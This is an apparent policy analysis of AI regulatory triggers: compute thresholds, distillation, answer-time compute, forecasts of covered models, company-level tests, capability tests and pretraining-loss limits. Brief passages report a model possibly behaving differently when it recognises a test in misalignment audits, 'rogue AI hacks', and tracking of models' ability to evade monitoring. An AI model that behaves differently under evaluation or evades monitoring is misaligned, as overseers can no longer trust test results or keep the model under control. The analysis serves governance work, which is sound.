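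**Distillation.** Teaching a 32-billion-parameter student on 4 billion tokens from DeepSeek R1 takes about 10²¹ FLOP, including the compute R1 uses to generate the tokens. That is 0.03% of the compute Alibaba used to pretrain the student, far below the EU's one-third threshold for modified models. The teacher's own training does not count towards the student's total. New York's legislature tried to close this gap in a bill it passed in June 2025, which covered models distilled from a covered model at a compute cost above $5 million. The distillation step here would cost a few thousand dollars in chip time, so that clause would apply only if the student's pretraining counted as well.

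If algorithmic efficiency improves threefold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, the compute needed for a given level of capability falls tenfold in a little over two years. A model that needed 10²⁶ FLOP at the start of 2025 would need about 10²⁵ in early 2027. Magic, a small coding company, needed only about 2 × 10²³ FLOP to match V4-Pro's pretraining. Its next run was about ten times larger and used a fifth of the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold.

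Repeating text and over-training both raise a model's training-compute count without making it proportionately more capable. Every pass over the text counts in full, although repeated text improves the model less than new text does. By the re-estimated DeepMind constants, over-training a model with 0.8 trillion active parameters to match the loss of one with 2.3 trillion takes nearly twice the training compute.

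A compute threshold therefore encourages developers to train larger models, which cost more to serve. A developer who wants the strongest model just under 10²⁵ FLOP should follow the compute-optimal split, which at 20 tokens per parameter means a dense model of about 290 billion parameters. At V4-Pro's ratio of 670 tokens per active parameter, the same compute would train a model with about 50 billion active parameters.

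**Compute at answer time.** None of the four laws counts the compute a model uses to answer questions after release. Toby Ord argued in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that this could derail regulation based on training compute. He distinguished customers' use of answer-time compute from a lab's internal use, such as generating practice attempts or training text. The laws can count the lab's share but not the customers' share, because that depends on how long each user lets the model think.

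The size of that gap is uncertain. If Epoch AI's guess is right that using ten times more compute per answer is worth about ten times more training compute, a 10²⁵ FLOP model could perform like a 10²⁶ one for anyone willing to pay. Using more compute per answer does not help with every task, and it is expensive at scale. It matters most for a few high-value uses, such as finding a software flaw, which also worry regulators.

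As training budgets grow, more models exceed any fixed compute threshold, while better methods let models below the threshold reach a given level of danger. A regulator can't fix both problems by moving the threshold, because raising it would miss more dangerous models and lowering it would cover even more models.

### How many models cross

Forecasters in 2025 worried most about the first problem, that too many models would exceed the thresholds. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected the largest training run of each year from investment, hardware prices and run length. It then assumed that the training compute of other models would be distributed below that run as it has been since 2010, extrapolated the total number of models, and drew samples to count how many exceeded each threshold.

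Epoch AI included only "notable" models, such as highly cited or record-setting ones, and counted each pretraining run once, so DeepSeek-V3 and R1 count as one model. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, by Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning (2025), makes a similar forecast for foundation models. Its ranges are 90% confidence intervals, while Epoch AI's low and high figures come from separate scenarios.

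| Forecast | Line | Date | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 10²⁶ | Start of 2027 | 10 | 30 | 80 |
| Epoch AI | 10²⁶ | 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |
| Kumar and Manning | 10²⁶ | End of 2028 | 45 | – | 148 |
| Kumar and Manning | 10²⁵ | End of 2028 | 103 | – | 306 |

The spread in Epoch AI's forecast comes mainly from different assumptions about the cost of the largest training cluster in 2030, which is limited to $30 billion in the conservative scenario and reaches $1 trillion in the aggressive one. Epoch AI corrected its central scenario because the first version implied more electricity use in 2030 than it found reasonable.

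Public figures allow a rough check on the first row. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 3 as the first model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Others known or thought to be above that threshold include Grok 4, GPT-4.5 and probably Claude Mythos 5. Most 2026 Claude models were below it, according to Anthropic's December disclosure.

The open-weight flagships were probably below the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold too. Kimi K3, with 104 billion active parameters, would need about 160 trillion pretraining tokens to reach it, and Qwen 3.8 would need about 175 trillion. The largest training set disclosed by a developer is about 40 trillion tokens. If neither model was pretrained on more than that, reinforcement learning would have to supply most of the compute for either to reach the threshold.

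Google, OpenAI and xAI may have several more large runs that outsiders can't see, but the total looks closer to the conservative figure of 10 than to the central forecast of 30, especially since companies now seem to release several products from one pretrained model. The number of models above 10²⁶ has therefore grown more slowly than the central forecast, and the more pressing problem with that threshold is that it misses strong models trained with less compute.

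Kimi K3 would pass the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP after training on 16 trillion tokens, about as many as Moonshot used for the much smaller Kimi K2. In May 2025, Epoch AI counted at least 324 models that were likely above the EU's lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP, of which only 156 were notable enough for its dataset.

A threshold that moves with the frontier, as Hooker suggested, would keep the number of covered models steadier. Kumar and Manning forecast that 14 to 16 models a year through 2028 will use training compute within a factor of ten of the largest run to date. Epoch AI's central estimate for a similar group is 11 models in 2030, though its scenarios range from 3 to 56.

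The drawback is that someone has to know the size of the largest run. If that is Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold today would be 5 × 10²⁵. If it is Mythos 5 and Nesov's original estimate of 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP is right, the threshold would be 1.3 × 10²⁶. A single record run would also remove every other developer's models from oversight, even though those models would be no safer than before.

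### The dispute over 10²⁵

Anthropic has proposed a federal law that would lower the US threshold to 10²⁵ FLOP for large developers. On 30 November 2026 David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that this is about a hundredth of the roughly 10²⁷ FLOP used to train leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. He argued that it would subject developers of less capable systems to rules meant for the most advanced ones. Rich companies could absorb the cost more easily, giving them an edge over small firms and independent developers.

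His figure for the frontier is too high for many current products. If most of the 2026 Claude models were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, the gap between them and the proposed line is less than tenfold, not a hundredfold. The state laws' 10²⁶ threshold for a frontier model excludes several models that advanced the frontier when Anthropic released them.

Sacks has a stronger point about cost. At 40% of the chips' theoretical speed in 16-bit arithmetic, Mistral's two-month run for Large 4 on 4,000 chips comes to 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP on H100s or 2 × 10²⁵ on Blackwell chips, which is near the 10²⁵ threshold either way. The run took about 5.8 million chip-hours, which would cost around $17 million at the $3 an hour that Erdil assumed for an H200. Heim and Koessler argued that because compute follows cost, a compute threshold would keep small firms out of reach of the rules, but a threshold of 10²⁵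 FLOP no longer does so.

A revenue test like the states' would protect most of the firms Sacks has in mind, so much of his objection would no longer apply if Anthropic's "large developers" means something similar. The remaining dispute would be about how demanding the duties should be. Publishing a safety framework costs little, but outside testing before every release costs much more.

California will soon have to review its own threshold, because SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend every year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a large frontier developer. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), includes the choice of which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. That choice matters more as the companies'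 duties grow, and in November the state released its next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

Lowering the compute threshold would not close every gap, because an event can fall outside a law's narrow definition of an incident no matter how much compute was used to train the model. SB 53 did not cover a 2026 hack involving OpenAI, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), published by the local news site Mission Local. The law defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Theft of a model's weights, for example, counts only if it leads to death or injury.

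### Tests of the company instead of the model

The $500 million revenue tests already apply to the developer rather than the model. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan went further in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), proposing that the law regulate companies whose spending on AI research passes a set amount. These companies would have the same duties however they divided their compute between pretraining, reinforcement learning and experiments. The approach would also cover models that a company uses only internally.

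In December 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and Senator Josh Becker introduced a bill to limit the share of computing power that AI labs can devote to recursive self-improvement, meaning the use of AI to build better AI. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* reports that the limits would apply to the five fastest-moving labs and that the state's emergency services office would adjust them every quarter. The labs would also file monthly safety reports for independent checking.

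Both versions miss capable small companies. Magic's strongest run cost about $4 million, and any test based on large revenue or spending would miss its developer. A revenue test also misses a lab that has raised billions but sells nothing yet. The California bill's definitions are a further problem, because a lab could describe the same experiment as either product development or self-improvement. A cap set as a share lets the absolute amount grow as fast as the lab's data centres.

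Even so, a company-level test fits the evidence on model size better than a compute threshold, because the choices that move a model across 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP hardly change a company's total spending. That test would miss a small developer that trains one efficient model, but tests of the model itself can cover this gap.

### Capability tests

Testing a model for dangerous abilities measures what lawmakers care about, regardless of how the developer trained the model. The Trump administration's June 2026 order uses this approach, with classified tests of cyber skills.

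However, a developer can calculate compute before a training run begins but can test a model only once it exists, when an employee or a thief could already misuse it. Results also depend on the tester's effort, so a low score doesn't show that a model is safe. A model that fails to produce a working attack on a small budget may succeed with better tools or ten times the thinking time. A model that recognises a test may also behave differently in it, as Claude Fable 5.2 may have done in Anthropic's misalignment audits.

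Many benchmarks have also become obsolete, while pretraining loss has held up as a measure of progress, according to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026). A legal trigger tied to a named benchmark would need constant replacement, and developers could tune their models to stay just under the score that triggers the law.

Good capability tests are expensive, so no regulator will run them on every uploaded model. Regulators need an inexpensive way to choose which models to test, and training compute is the obvious candidate. Heim and Koessler proposed something close to this. If capability tests follow, the compute threshold can be low, because a harmless model that crosses it faces a test instead of a full set of duties.

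### Limits on pretraining loss

Pachocki published OpenAI's loss curve partly to support a new kind of limit. Developers would adopt shared limits based on loss and other measurements, and commit not to cross each one until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone.

Unlike compute, loss reflects pretraining progress from any source. If a better algorithm lets a developer reach the same loss with a tenth of the compute, the model still reaches the same loss limit. Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee who prefers loss to compute because much of the recent acceleration in AI research seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

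In an essay, Pachocki acknowledges four problems with limiting pretraining perplexity. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) list them in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Labs measure loss in ways that are hard to compare, a given loss does not correspond to any particular dangerous ability, pretraining loss does not reflect anything done after pretraining, and nobody knows how low loss can go. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could solve the first problem fairly easily with a shared test set.

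Kaplan replied on 4 December that loss is an excellent research tool but has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) ("Anthropic responds to the idea of an AI speed limit"), a Chinese news report, sets them out:

1. Loss misses what reinforcement learning adds. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but also a lower capability score, so a loss limit would have stopped the weaker model first.
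2. A developer could make its loss look worse without weakening the model, which would evade the limit at almost no cost.
3. A limit on pretraining alone would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training environments contributed to some recent incidents.

The second drawback comes from the logarithm in the definition of loss. Larsen and colleagues describe a model that never outputs the letter Z. It gives every token containing a Z zero probability, and because −ln 0 is infinite, its measured loss is infinite. The model could still be extremely capable.

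An auditor would catch that trick at once, but a developer could raise the loss less obviously by having the model put 5% of its probability on meaningless tokens. The loss would rise by −ln 0.95, or about 0.05, which is twice the predicted difference between Gopher and Chinchilla. Filtering out the meaningless tokens would restore the original model. Larsen and colleagues think auditors who could read the training code and data would usually notice deliberate gaming. They are less sure about honest changes, such as a new tokeniser or a different training objective, that happen to raise the loss.

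Larsen and colleagues also worry that, under the limit, researchers would keep finding better algorithms that no developer could use in full. If the limit ended, or one company broke it, progress could jump most of the way back to the old trend. Thieves could also steal the unused methods and use them sooner. Larsen and colleagues note that almost every way of slowing AI creates some backlog like this, and suggest limiting algorithmic research as well.

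Larsen and colleagues still support Pachocki's proposal because a weak shared standard can improve over time and any delay gives more time for safety work. This reasoning is persuasive on gaming and the backlog, but less so on reinforcement learning, because they find it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce an AI researcher better than any human. In that case, a loss limit would not hold back the development that most worries them.

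Kaplan proposes that developers also track a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. This partly addresses Mowshowitz's complaint, made four days earlier, that Anthropic preferred capability tests but had not named a concrete metric. However, these measures are harder to obtain than loss and have the same difficulties as capability tests.

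A loss limit would also push developers toward smaller models, the opposite of a compute threshold's effect. Developers could reach the same loss with different combinations of parameters and training text, and if a model will be heavily used, a smaller one trained on more text than is compute-optimal costs less overall. The smaller model also needs less compute to generate practice attempts, which makes reinforcement learning even more attractive and strengthens the incentive that Kaplan fears.
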